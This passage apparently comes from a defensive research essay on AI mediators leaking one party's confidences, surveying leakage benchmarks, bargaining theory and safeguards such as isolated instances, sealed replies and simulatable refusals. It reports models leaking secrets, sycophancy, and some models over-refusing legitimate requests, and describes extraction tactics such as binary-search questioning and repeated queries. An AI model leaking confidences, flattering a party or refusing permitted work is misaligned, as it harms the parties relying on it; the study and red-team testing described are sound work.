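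*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's ordinary replies can reveal a secret even when the model refuses to state it. The researchers gave eight commercial models a random number to keep secret, and none disclosed it in 160 direct requests. They then set the models unrelated tasks, such as listing numbers, and trained a separate model to guess the secret from the replies. In the best configurations, it recovered every two-digit secret held by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of the four-digit secrets held by Opus. Two models gave away almost nothing about secrets of four digits or more.

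The leak probably occurs because a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, and that avoidance is detectable. Other numbers in the same input, which the model had not been told to protect, stayed hidden. With Opus 4.6, the guesses were right for about 5% of digits, no better than chance, when the secrecy instruction was one short line, and for 64% when it was a long and emphatic policy. An operator who responded to a leak by writing a sterner instruction could make the leak worse.

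These results need some discounting because Fairoze and colleagues chose the tasks and guessing methods that worked best, and open-ended writing tasks revealed almost nothing about the numbers. In a second experiment, closer to a mediator's work, they tried to infer from Opus 4.6's routine writing which facts about a user were in its input. Their trained model detected 64% of the facts that were present but wrongly flagged 32% of those that weren't, and the experiment used only one user's profile. A has an advantage because it can ask for advice on the matter the secret concerns, whereas these tasks were unrelated to the secret.

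Finally, the mediator's proposals can reveal B's ceiling. Suppose A has told the mediator that it needs at least seven inspections, and the mediator proposes nine, the midpoint between A's minimum and B's ceiling. If A knows that the mediator splits the difference, it can double nine and subtract seven to get B's ceiling, eleven. A has then learned as much from one proposal as from five questions. This leak requires no sycophancy, because splitting the difference is neutral. A mediator that leaned towards A would propose ten or eleven, and A could read B's ceiling almost directly from the proposal.

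A series of proposals can reveal more than a single proposal. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes how the timing, size and pattern of an AI negotiator's concessions can show how close it is to its limit. A mediator that revises its proposals after each private session may reveal a party's limit in a similar way. Yang and Nyarko had their mediator draft proposals from both sides' confidential interviews, but didn't measure what those proposals revealed.

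### How often models give secrets away

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025), the most relevant negotiation test, simulated 200 negotiations among three to seven AI agents. Each agent represented one party and held information that the party had reason to hide. In one simulation, the parties negotiate how to add renewable power to an electricity grid. A commissioner needs a quick deal because of a planned data centre, which a nondisclosure agreement forbids him to mention. The GPT-5 agent playing him told another party that a "new mega project" was coming.

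The agents could message one another or the whole group for up to ten rounds. GPT-5 then read each transcript and judged which private items a reader could infer. In half of the experiment, the agents had no indication of which items were private. In the other half, their instructions listed the private items and the penalties for disclosing them. The table gives the percentage of private items that leaked.

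| Model | No privacy instructions | Explicit instructions | Disclosed in full despite instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7 | 31.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5 | 32.5 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 50.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 | 61.4 | 56.0 | 8.0 |

(In the results, GPT-5's 35.1% is the rate without explicit instructions, although the abstract gives it as the rate with them.) Most of the leaks were hints and partial disclosures, so a filter that searched the agents' messages for the secret itself would have missed them.

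Agents that met more of a task's requirements also tended to leak more secrets, which suggests that they made progress by revealing them. But GPT-5 generally met the most requirements and leaked the least, so an agent can be useful without leaking much.

The agents in *MAGPIE* are negotiators, not mediators, so each holds only its own party's secrets and has instructions to protect that party's interests. A mediator model holds every party's secrets, and when it talks to A, nobody in the conversation represents B. A mediator could therefore leak more than a negotiator. But a mediator has no stake in the deal, so it has less reason to trade a secret for a concession.

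No one appears to have repeated the experiment with the models of late 2026, but several newer studies test them in office work. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) uses 265 workplace tasks in which several employees share one AI system. In the version most like mediation, each employee has an agent, and a coordinator carries information between the agents. The instructions stressed privacy, but with GPT-6 Astra the system still exposed 16.6% of the facts that a colleague was not entitled to see. The rate was 13.0% with Claude Fable 5.1 and 10.8% with Claude Sonnet 5. A fact counted as exposed if it leaked in any of three runs.

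Leakage depended mostly on how relevant the information looked. In a version where one agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol could see everything, it passed on 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task. It passed on 35.7% of the private details attached to useful facts, such as the medical reason for an absence, and 42.9% of the facts that seemed relevant but should not have affected the decision. This puts B's ceiling at risk, because it is directly relevant to A's questions. The employees in these tasks were also cooperative, whereas A would be trying to get the secret.

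*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) found higher leak rates when AI agents handled email, calendars and documents. Claude Opus 5 leaked something in 32.5% of 936 tasks in its best configuration, GPT-6 Astra in 36.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 94.4%. The test used only tasks that had made another model leak, so these rates overstate how often agents leak in ordinary work. The comparisons between kinds of information are more useful. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details but 84.7% of personal preferences. They protect obviously secret information much better than information that is secret only because of the situation, and a reservation point looks more like a preference than a card number.

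When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks in which Opus 5 leaked at least once rose from 32.5% to 46.0%. A delegation that gets nothing from its first question therefore has a reason to ask it again.

Giving a model vague wording for a secret can lead it to raise the subject. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tested eight somewhat older models in simulated social situations. In one kind, which resembles mediation, a coordinator collects private information from several people, such as their salary expectations, and must not reveal one person's to another. Without privacy instructions, the coordinators leaked between 6% and 20% of the private items. When the researchers gave agents vaguer phrases to use in place of sensitive details, some began to discuss matters they would otherwise not have mentioned. A mediator allowed to say that B "has some flexibility"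 might likewise bring up B's flexibility when A hadn't asked.

In the studies so far, agents mostly leak by accident, but in a large negotiation competition run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), some competitors set out to extract secrets. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another about 120,000 times. The final version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). One agent that got its opponents to reveal private information performed very well, especially at claiming value for itself. Vaccaro concluded that AI agents "can be easily tricked into revealing their private information".

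All the agents in the earlier version ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a current mediator would probably be harder to trick. But the competition shows that people design agents to extract secrets when they have an incentive to, and that doing so can benefit them.

### Whether sycophancy makes leakage worse

A mediator eager to please A would plausibly leak more of B's secrets, but no study seems to have measured this. *MAGPIE* scored agents for sycophancy, among other behaviours, but didn't test whether the more sycophantic agents leaked more. GPT-4 agents leaked the most in the paper's main experiment, and they were often sycophantic when mixed with GPT-5 agents. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this is very weak evidence that sycophancy increases leaks.

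*Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (2024) comes closest to measuring this risk. It tested whether a follow-up message that exploits a model's sycophancy helps extract the model's instructions and reference documents. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) states more generally that sycophancy makes models more prone to this kind of leak. Neither source concerns mediation, where the information at risk is another party's confidences rather than the model's own instructions.

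The evidence is mixed on whether more helpful agents leak more. *Capable but Careless* (2026) compared 15 computer-use agents and found only a weak association between completing tasks and leaking information (a correlation of 0.49, with p = 0.06). Twelve of the 15 leaked in more than half of their scenarios, but Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% while refusing only 1.7% of tasks. In *AgentCIScope*, every agent completed more than 93% of its tasks, but leakage rates ranged from about a third to nearly 100%. A helpful model can evidently protect confidential information, so an operator need not accept leaks to get a useful mediator.

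Sycophancy could still matter, because these tests measure whether a model completes a task, not whether it takes the side of the person asking. Two mediators could be equally useful to A, yet only one might be willing to use B's secret on A's behalf.

### What a leak is worth

*When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) uses a simple example to put a value on one side's secret. Two sides dispute something worth 1, such as a territory. Side 1 demands a share, and side 2 either accepts or goes to war. Side 1 would win the war, and everything in dispute, with probability *p*. War reduces side 1's payoff by 0.1. It reduces side 2's payoff by either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only side 2 knows which.

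Side 2 accepts any demand that leaves it at least as well off as war would. A low-cost side 2 therefore accepts demands up to *p* + 0.1, and a high-cost one up to *p* + 0.5. The table shows what side 1 can expect.

| What side 1 does | If side 2's cost is low | If side 2's cost is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands *p* + 0.1 | *p* + 0.1 | *p* + 0.1 | *p* + 0.1 |
| Demands *p* + 0.5 | *p* − 0.1 (war) | *p* + 0.5 | *p* + 0.2 |
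| Learns the cost, then demands the most side 2 will accept | *p* + 0.1 | *p* + 0.5 | *p* + 0.3 |

If side 1 doesn't know the secret, it does best by demanding *p* + 0.5, even though this leads to war half the time. Knowing the secret raises its expected payoff from *p* + 0.2 to *p* + 0.3, a gain of a tenth of everything in dispute.

In this case the leak hurts nobody, because it prevents the war and a high-cost side 2 would have faced the larger demand anyway. But the leak hurts side 2 if side 1 would otherwise have been cautious. Suppose there is only a one-in-four chance that side 2's cost is high. If side 1 demands *p* + 0.5, it gets only *p* + 0.05 on average, so if it doesn't know side 2's cost, it will demand *p* + 0.1. If side 2's cost is high and this leaks, side 1 raises its demand by 0.4, and side 2 loses that amount.

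Now suppose that side 1 learns the cost only from what side 2 tells the mediator. If side 2 has a high cost and says so, it faces a demand of *p* + 0.5. If it instead convinces side 1 that its cost is low, it faces a demand of *p* + 0.1 and gains 0.4, so it should lie. Side 1 can work this out too, so it ignores the report and, in the original example, goes back to the demand that risks war.

If B expects the mediator to leak, it has the same reason to mislead the mediator as it has to mislead A. It might say that its ceiling is six, the number it has already offered in public. A needs at least seven, so the mediator would conclude that no deal is possible, even though any number from seven to eleven would suit both sides. The talks could then fail even if the mediator hasn't leaked anything.

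B could also use the leak against A. It could falsely tell the mediator that its ceiling is eight and let A draw out the number with five questions. A might trust the number more because it had worked to get it, and settle for eight when it could have had eleven. So being able to probe the mediator doesn't necessarily benefit A.

B could tell the mediator nothing. People do withhold information while revealing it could cost them money. In an auction experiment by Onderstal and Yang (2020), cited by Yang and Nyarko, suppliers knew which location a buyer preferred, and revealing this before the auction could push the price down. Only 42% of bidders recommended the location before the auction, while 94% of winning suppliers did so afterwards. Experienced lawyers already hold some information back from human mediators, and they would have reason to hold back everything important from a mediator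 known to leak.

### When a mediator can add nothing

Fey and Ramsay prove a much more general result, which covers any form of bargaining in which each side can always choose to fight instead of settling. The set of possible equilibrium outcomes is the same whether the two sides first talk to each other for as long as they like or talk to a mediator, publicly or in private. (In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.) A mediator that knows only what the parties tell it can't bring about any outcome that they couldn't have reached by talking directly.

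Mediation can reproduce any outcome of direct talks, since the parties can make their statements in public and ignore the mediator. Direct talks can also reproduce any outcome of mediation. A mediator in effect applies a rule that turns the parties' reports into recommended actions, perhaps with some randomness, and the parties can apply that rule themselves. At the same moment, each announces its cost and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two random numbers and drop any whole part, which gives a random number that neither can rig, and use it in place of the mediator's randomness. If either side departs from the recommendation, both reject the settlement and fight. It was already in each side's interest to tell the mediator the truth, so it is also in their interest to announce it openly.

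The proof assumes that each side's secret concerns only its own costs, so the secret doesn't affect what the other side would get from a war. It also assumes that nobody can force a settlement on either side, and that the mediator has no information of its own, can't check what it hears and can't reward or punish anyone. The mediator may, however, have any preferences, including a bias towards one side. Removing an AI mediator's sycophancy would therefore not by itself make it safe for B to be honest. If A learns what B has said and acts on it, B has the same reason to lie to a neutral mediator as to a biased one.

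A mediator with evidence that the parties can't get themselves can tell them something useful without drawing on what either side told it in confidence. In a 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates showed both governments US intelligence and war-gaming results about what a war would do to them. An operator could similarly give a mediator model satellite images, or a technical study of how many inspections reliable verification requires.

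The historical record mostly fits this result. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed 688 disputes from 1937 to 1984 and found that mediators who only carried information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They also cite Savun (2008), who estimated that mediation succeeds about 40% of the time when the mediator has a lot of independent information and 1% when it has none. But Savun measured information partly by a mediator's trade and alliances with the parties, which also give it influence over them. In an experiment by Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2003), 212 students played out a border dispute. Mediators who could only pass messages and discuss ideas did not improve the students' payoffs but made agreement more likely, which suggests that real people may fail to reach agreements they could in theory have reached without a mediator.

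The theorem is compatible with the gains that mediators achieve in deals with several issues, partly because it compares mediation with the best that the parties could do by talking directly, and they often do much worse. Yang and Nyarko cite Thompson and Hrebec's (1996) review of 32 studies, in which negotiators who wanted the same outcome on an issue failed to agree on it one time in five. A mediator that notices the shared preference helps both sides, even though they could have found it themselves.

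The other reason is that the theorem concerns secrets about the cost of fighting, which one side can use to demand more from the other. In a deal with several issues, the useful secret is often which issue each side cares about most, and revealing it can help both. For example, Yang and Nyarko's mediator improved sales by adding terms such as payment dates after the parties had settled the price.

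A and B may be able to make a similar trade. B might care more about advance notice than about the number of inspections, while A cares mainly about the number. B could tell the mediator this without revealing its ceiling, the most inspections it would accept, and the mediator could propose more inspections with two days' notice before each. This is still somewhat risky, because A could demand a lot in return for the notice if it learned how badly B wanted it. Confiding the ceiling is far riskier, because A could use it to demand that many inspections and offer nothing in return.

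## Limiting what the mediator's answers disclose

B can protect its ceiling by telling nobody, but a mediator that knows neither side's limits can't help much. So the operator must decide which confidential information the mediator may use and how much of it the replies may reveal. The safest arrangements don't rely on the model's discretion, which sycophancy could weaken just when A presses for an answer.

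### Keeping B's secrets out of A's sessions

The strongest safeguard is never to give the model that answers A anything B said in confidence. This works for the same reason as blinding. The model receives the same text whatever B's ceiling is, so however many questions A asks, A can't learn more about the ceiling than public information already shows.

The operator runs separate instances of the model for A and B, each with its own memory, and keeps B's transcripts out of every file and search tool that A's instance can reach. The operator also needs to prevent less obvious leaks. B's ceiling can reach A's sessions through a shared summary of "progress so far", further training on earlier private conversations, or a staff member who has read both sides' transcripts and then adjusts the instructions for A's instance.

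This separation prevents the mediator from doing some of what the parties want. In Golann and Kimbler's exercise, a defence lawyer is about to walk out over a misunderstanding, and the mediator can stop him only because she knows the plaintiff's real figure. An instance that has no information about B can't warn A in this way, and can't tell A that a demand is hopeless unless public evidence shows it. It becomes something like A's private adviser, and two sycophantic advisers might leave the parties further apart than when they began. So the operator also needs a component that has information from both sides.

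### Joint proposals

The component that writes proposals (the drafter) can safely have access to more information if it never converses with either party. It reads both sides' confidential material, writes a single proposal and sends the same text to A and B. The proposal takes effect only if both accept. Yang and Nyarko's mediator drafted its proposals this way, but their experiment didn't test whether a party could exploit it.

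Some evidence suggests that a drafter can use exact information better than the negotiators can. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents trade and bargain for their own gain, and varied what each agent knew about the other. In one experiment, a language model mediated by proposing trades that took effect only if both agents privately accepted. The mediator did best when it alone knew exactly how much each side valued the goods.

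Giving negotiators the other side's exact values had mixed effects. In the main trading game, agents knew either which goods the other side preferred or exactly how much it valued them. The exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. Several models used the extra detail to make more counteroffers that increased their own gain but shrank the total. These figures measure gains from trade, not how much a party would learn from studying a mediator's proposals.

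In a separate bargaining game over a single price, Erdogan and colleagues tried a much coarser signal, which disclosed only whether any price would benefit both sides. An operator might want its drafter to tell A and B whether an agreement is possible, because this could keep them talking without revealing a number. But A can use the signal to search for B's limit. If A falsely tells the drafter that it needs at least seventeen inspections and hears that no agreement is possible, it learns that B's ceiling is below seventeen and can then try nine. The operator should therefore have both sides submit their limits once, before either hears anything, and give the signal only once.

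The drafter's silence can be just as revealing. If it makes no proposal whenever the stated limits don't overlap, A can again claim a high minimum and see whether a proposal arrives. Issuing a proposal on a fixed schedule, whatever the parties have told the drafter, prevents this. The drafter also shouldn't explain its proposals in private, because A would ask why it chose nine, and the answer could reveal what B had told it.

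Even a drafter that follows these rules discloses private information when it makes repeated proposals. If the parties see each other's replies, A can refuse every proposal, note which ones B accepts, and adjust what it tells the drafter so that the next number splits the remaining range. A learns from each round whether B's ceiling is above or below the proposed number, and needs about five rounds to find it.

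Simultaneous sealed replies make this harder. Each side sends its reply to the operator's software, which announces only whether both accepted. If A refuses, there is no deal whatever B said, so A learns nothing. To learn anything, A has to accept, and it is then bound if B accepts too. The table shows how many different ceilings A could distinguish using only the replies.

| Rounds | Replies visible to both sides | Sealed replies |
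|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |

The number of outcomes A could observe doubles each round if replies are visible, but grows by only one if they are sealed. With sealed replies, A can learn only whether a joint acceptance happened and in which round, because the first one ends the process.

Sealed replies aren't enough if the number of rounds is unlimited. A could insist on twenty, then nineteen, then eighteen, and accept each proposal. B would refuse nine times and accept at eleven, giving A the best deal B was willing to give. B could also refuse acceptable proposals in the hope that A would come down to its own minimum of seven, and both sides might then wait a long time.

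A cap on the number of rounds deals with this problem, since a party that refuses an acceptable proposal in the last round may lose the agreement. But a cap can also hurt honest parties, who may use up a round by refusing a good proposal over one badly drafted clause. Sealing the replies hurts them much less, since they lose only the chance to reconsider after hearing that the other side was willing. An operator should probably seal the replies in every case and allow perhaps three rounds, with time to correct the wording before each reply.

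### Instructions and refusals

The operator's easiest safeguard, and the weakest, is to put both sides' secrets in the model's input and tell it not to reveal them. Such instructions reduced leaks only modestly in negotiations simulated by Juneja and colleagues, and Fairoze and colleagues' results suggest that a stricter instruction can make leaks worse. An instruction is worth having as a backup, but the operator should not rely on it to protect anything important.

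If the parties still want the mediator to answer some questions about the other side, ordinary software can store B's ceiling, the most inspections B would accept. The software answers one fixed question, "Would B accept *n* inspections?", with yes, no or a refusal. The model passes A's question to the software and relays the reply, so the model never has access to the ceiling. The hard part is deciding when the software should refuse.

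Database researchers ran into this problem when they tried to answer statistical questions without exposing individual records. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example. A user asks for the sum of three people's values and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three. If the largest were 7, the answer wouldn't show whose it was, so a program that checked the data before answering would give it. If the largest were 5, all three would have to be 5, so the program would refuse, and the refusal would reveal all three values.

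A refusal can also reveal values later, when the user combines it with another answer. In Shmatikov's second example, the values lie between 0 and 100, and the program refuses any answer that would fix a value to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two values, which means that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. The program then gives the sum of the second and third values, which is 50, so the second can't be close to 100. The user now knows that the first two are at most 1 and that the third is 49 or 50.

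Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed simulatable refusal rules as a solution. A refusal rule is simulatable if someone could predict every refusal from the questions and earlier answers, without seeing the secret data. Such refusals reveal nothing new, because the user could have predicted them. Kenthapadi's thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, reports that attackers could exploit some earlier programs that lacked this property to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

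For the two states, the gatekeeper might have a rule that it must always leave A with at least eight possible ceilings. B has publicly offered six inspections, so A starts with the range from 6 to 32. A asks about seventeen and is told "no", which leaves 6 to 16. Then A asks about eight. The true answer is "yes", which would leave the nine values from 8 to 16, so a gatekeeper that looked at B's real ceiling would answer. It would refuse only if the ceiling were 6 or 7, so a refusal would tell A that the ceiling was one of those two values.

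A simulatable gatekeeper checks whether *any* ceiling still possible from A's point of view would produce an answer that revealed too much. A "no" would leave only 6 and 7, so the gatekeeper refuses to answer, whatever the ceiling is. No question can divide the remaining eleven values into two groups of at least eight, so after a single answer the gatekeeper must refuse any question that would narrow the range further. That will annoy an honest delegation, but no rule can allow many exact answers about a number and still keep it secret.

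The refusals should use a fixed text and arrive after a fixed delay. If the model words them itself, their tone or length could depend on something it shouldn't reveal. The gatekeeper must also account for what A learns elsewhere, for example from the drafter's proposals, or A will know more than the rule assumes. No published work appears to have tested simulatable refusals in a language model mediator, but their guarantee is mathematical and would hold for this kind of gatekeeper.

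### Deliberate noise

Instead of refusing, the gatekeeper can sometimes give the wrong answer on purpose. Suppose it flips each yes or no with probability 0.25. A perfectly reliable answer to an evenly balanced question carries one bit of information. An answer that is wrong a quarter of the time carries at most

1 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.19 bits.

Finding one value among 32 takes five bits. At 0.189 bits per answer, A would need at least 27 answers on average, instead of five, to be nearly certain of B's ceiling.

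Differential privacy is the standard way to measure this kind of protection. For a single secret such as B's ceiling, a method of answering is ε-differentially private if, for any two possible ceilings *x* and *x′* and any reply *y*,

*P*(*y* | *x*) ≤ e^ε × *P*(*y* | *x′*)

No reply may be more than e^ε times as likely under one ceiling as under another, so a small ε means strong protection. If B would accept seventeen, the gatekeeper answers "yes" with probability 0.75. Otherwise, it answers "yes" with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so ε for each answer is ln 3, or about 1.1.

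The disclosures from separate answers add up because the probabilities of independent answers multiply. The table shows the worst case for B when A starts with even odds between two possible ceilings and every question helps A distinguish them.

| Answers | Total cost (ε) | Odds change by up to | A's certainty can rise from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 9 | 90% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 243 | 99.6% |
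| 10 | 11.0 | 59,049 | 99.998% |

The operator can set a limit on total privacy loss and stop answering A's questions once they reach it. But to keep the total for five answers within 1.1, the gatekeeper would have to flip each answer with a probability of about 0.445. It would then be right only 55% of the time, and few delegations would bother to ask it anything.

Noise also fails if the gatekeeper randomizes its answer again each time a question is repeated. A could ask each of its five questions 21 times and take the majority answer, which would be right 99.4% of the time. Those 105 questions would give it a 97% chance of learning the exact ceiling. The gatekeeper must store its first reply and return it every time, whichever member of A's delegation asks. It must also treat "Would B refuse eleven?" as the same question as "Would B accept eleven?", which is another reason to allow only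 one wording.

Stored answers give some lasting protection. Even if A asked about every number in the range, its best guess at a ceiling well inside the range would be exactly right only about a third of the time. But the guess would be within two inspections of the ceiling about 70% of the time, which may be accurate enough for A.

B may change its ceiling after the gatekeeper has answered. If the gatekeeper recalculates its answers using the same random flips, A can tell from any changed answer that B's ceiling has moved past that number. If it makes new flips, A gets a second, independent set of answers. The gatekeeper can avoid both problems by keeping the old answers until a date agreed in advance, but A's information may then be out of date.

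Noise can seriously harm honest users. Suppose A sincerely wants to know whether B would accept seven inspections, the fewest that A could live with. One time in four, the gatekeeper wrongly answers no, and A may leave the talks even though any number from seven to eleven would have suited both sides. Noise works much better in a survey of thousands of people, where the errors mostly cancel out, than in a negotiation with one secret and one decision.

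The parties would also need to know about the flips in advance, because a party that discovered secret randomisation would have good reason to stop believing the mediator. For a single number like B's ceiling, a simulatable refusal is usually better than a noisy answer. Nobody appears to have tested deliberate noise in a language model mediator either.

### Committing in advance to a blurring rule

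Mediation theory offers a subtler form of noise, in which the mediator adds randomness to its proposals instead of its answers. It announces a partly random rule for turning the parties' confidential reports into proposals, so neither side can deduce from a proposal what the other reported. If the mediator reliably follows the rule, the parties can report honestly without hurting their own position.

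Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, worked out the best such rule for a simple conflict. Two sides dispute a resource, and each is either strong or weak, which only it knows. They can agree on a division or fight, and fighting destroys part of the resource. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the rule with particular numbers. The resource is worth 100, and a fight reduces it to 70. Two equally strong sides then get 35 each, while a strong side facing a weak one takes all 70. Each side has an even chance of being strong. The best rule is as follows:

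| Confidential reports | The mediator's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 for the strong side with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise quits, and the sides fight |

The rule has to satisfy two conditions. First, a party must do at least as well by telling the truth as by lying. A weak side that admits its weakness gets 50 if the other side is weak and 37.5 on average if the other side is strong, or 43.75 overall. If it pretends to be strong, it gets 62.5 on average against a weak opponent but only 25 against a strong one, because half the time the mediator quits and it loses the fight. That is also 43.75 overall, so it gains nothing by lying.

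Second, each side must be willing to accept what the mediator proposes. A strong side that receives a 50–50 proposal can't tell what its opponent reported. Under the rule, the opponent has a 3/7 chance of being weak, so fighting would yield an average of 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50, the same as the proposal offers. If the strong side knew its opponent was weak, it would fight for the 70.

If both sides report honestly, this rule produces peace 87.5% of the time. Without the blurring, a strong side would always get 70–30 against a weak one, so a weak side would be more tempted to pretend to be strong. To keep weak sides honest, the mediator would then have to quit in 80% of the cases where both sides reported strength, and the rate of peace would fall to 80%. The mediator therefore prevents some fights by concealing that a side is weak, which it can do only because it hears the reports in private.

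This seems to contradict Fey and Ramsay's proof that such a mediator adds nothing to direct talks. Hörner and colleagues explain that in Fey and Ramsay's model, each side's secret concerns only its own costs, while in theirs the secret is strength, which also affects what the other side would get from a fight. B's ceiling could be either kind of secret. Blurring may not help if the ceiling depends on how much B's parliament dislikes inspections, because Fey and Ramsay's result is then the more relevant one. It might help if the ceiling depends on what B has hidden at its sites, since that also matters to A.

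This works only if the mediator commits to the rule. In *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, Salamanca calls such a rule a mediation plan. The mediator meets the informed party privately, then gives the other side a recommendation that deliberately distorts what it heard. The distortion encourages honesty because it limits how well the other side can use the information against the party that disclosed it.

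A sycophantic mediator would break the commitment. Suppose that, to please a party that has just claimed to be strong, it always proposes 70–30 in that party's favor when the other side has reported weakness. A weak side then gets 40 on average if it is honest and 47.5 if it lies. Or suppose the mediator never quits, because quitting disappoints both sides, and proposes 50–50 whenever both report strength. A weak side then gets 43.75 if it is honest and 56.25 if it lies, assuming its opponent accepts. In either case, weak parties have a reason to lie to the mediator. A passing remark can do similar damage. If the mediator proposes 50–50 but hints to a strong party that the other side "may be more flexible than it looks", that party has a reason to refuse.

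Salamanca studies openly biased mediators, which favour one side but commit to a publicly known plan. In that model, when the two sides' interests are far apart but the informed party is unlikely to misrepresent what it knows, a mediator that favours the uninformed side can be useful. One that favours the informed side protects it by passing on nothing. A sycophantic mediator, by contrast, may favour A in A's sessions and B in B's, so neither party can rely on a fixed plan.

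The obvious remedy is to have ordinary software apply the rule and make the random choices, while the language model interviews the parties and delivers the proposal word for word. The model may still have to decide whether a rambling account reports strength or weakness. Sycophancy could affect that judgement, so each party should confirm its own report before the software uses it.

Casella and colleagues tested mediation with real people, using a computer that applied the published rule exactly. Weak players admitted their weakness to the computer in 57% of cases, compared with 31% when they wrote directly to their opponents. But players reached peace 55% of the time with the mediator and 57% without it, far below the 87.5% that the theory allows. When other participants played the mediator and could propose what they liked, players reached peace 50% of the time.

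The rule leaves no margin for dishonesty, which was part of the trouble. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, a strong player who receives a 50–50 proposal should refuse it, because fighting has an expected payoff of about 50.3. In the experiment, strong players who had reported honestly refused more than a third of these proposals. An operator could leave some margin by making 50–50 proposals less often when the reports differ, but that would make honesty less attractive to weak players. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule with a language model as mediator, and the experiment with people gives little reason to expect it would work well immediately.

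Some of the loss comes from having to give the parties a reason to be honest. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) compares a mediator that has to ask the parties for their private information with one that can read it directly because they agreed to share it before they knew what it would be. In the situations it analyses, having to ask makes the parties worse off unless sharing nothing was already best. If B's private information is in records that the operator can check, such as maintenance logs for the sites, B could agree at the outset to give the drafter access to them. The drafter would then not need to reward B for telling the truth about their contents.

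The operator should also settle a single blurring rule for all issues before the delegations receive their instructions. Salamanca's *Mediation Design by an Informed Party* shows that a party choosing the rule after learning its secret can reveal that secret by its choice. If B asked for heavy blurring on the number of inspections and none on anything else, A could reasonably suspect that B's ceiling was well above its public offer.

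## Testing the mediator before talks and detecting manipulation during them

Researchers have tested some of these safeguards separately and others not at all, so an operator needs its own evidence that they work together. Ordinary evaluations won't provide it, because nobody in them is trying to sway the model in their own favor. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that language models acting as judges kept their verdicts when asked again neutrally, but were easily persuaded to reverse them when someone challenged the verdict in conversation, especially by citing an authority. Repeating the questions neutrally would not have revealed this weakness.

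### A party paid to win

A better test gives someone a reason to exploit the mediator. The operator recruits people, or runs models, to play State A, and rewards them for obtaining favourable assessments of A's proposal and for guessing B's ceiling. A comparison group plays A with the same proposal but honestly tries to find out what the mediator thinks, and receives the same reward whatever the answer.

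The operator has to hold four things constant, or it won't know what caused a difference between the groups:

- **The facts.** Both groups receive the same file. Exploiting players may reorder, stress or omit facts but may not invent any, since otherwise the test would measure how well the mediator detects lies.
- **The secret.** Software draws B's ceiling at random for each session, so players can't work it out from the file or hear it from an earlier player.
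- **The number of questions.** Each player gets, say, twenty private questions and five requests for an assessment.
- **Knowledge of the safeguards.** Exploiting players receive a full description of them. A real delegation will have weeks to work them out, so a safeguard that depends on secrecy will probably fail.

The players should represent the inspecting state in half of the sessions and the inspected state in the other half. *DRAssist* (2025) found that all three models tested on disputes over web domain names leaned towards the complainant. If every player represented the inspecting state, a mediator with a similar lean towards inspecting states would appear to favour whoever is asking.

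Using models to play the parties costs little, but they may be too easy on the mediator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were uniformly polite, less accusatory than real ones and quicker to change their approach, which created an "easy mode" for the system under test. Better instructions may not help much. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model simulating a search system's user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and a classifier could still tell the two apart after every change the researchers made to the prompt. Long, polite messages are less of a problem when testing a mediator, because foreign ministries write them too. It matters more that simulated parties change their approach quickly, because a real delegation may keep pushing after a refusal.

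The operator can have people invent tactics and have models try thousands of variations on them. In a similar experiment, described in *Review Arcade* (2026), a model revised research papers ten times to raise the scores that an AI reviewer gave them, under instructions not to change the content substantially. Scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. A delegation would do better, because it could go back to its earlier wording whenever a revision backfired.

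The test also needs ordinary requests that the mediator should fulfil, because otherwise a mediator that refuses everything will score best. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models as agents representing one person while someone else tried to extract that person's secrets. Three models failed in more than half of the trials, almost always by refusing legitimate requests. They leaked secrets in only 3% of trials, compared with 12% for the nine best models, so a test that counted only leaks would have ranked the three worst models first.

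Some cases should also contain a new fact that ought to change the verdict, because a model trained to resist pressure may resist evidence too. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) tests legal AI with such pairs, using both changes that should alter a judgement and changes that should not.

### What to measure

The test should produce three numbers. The figures in the table are invented.

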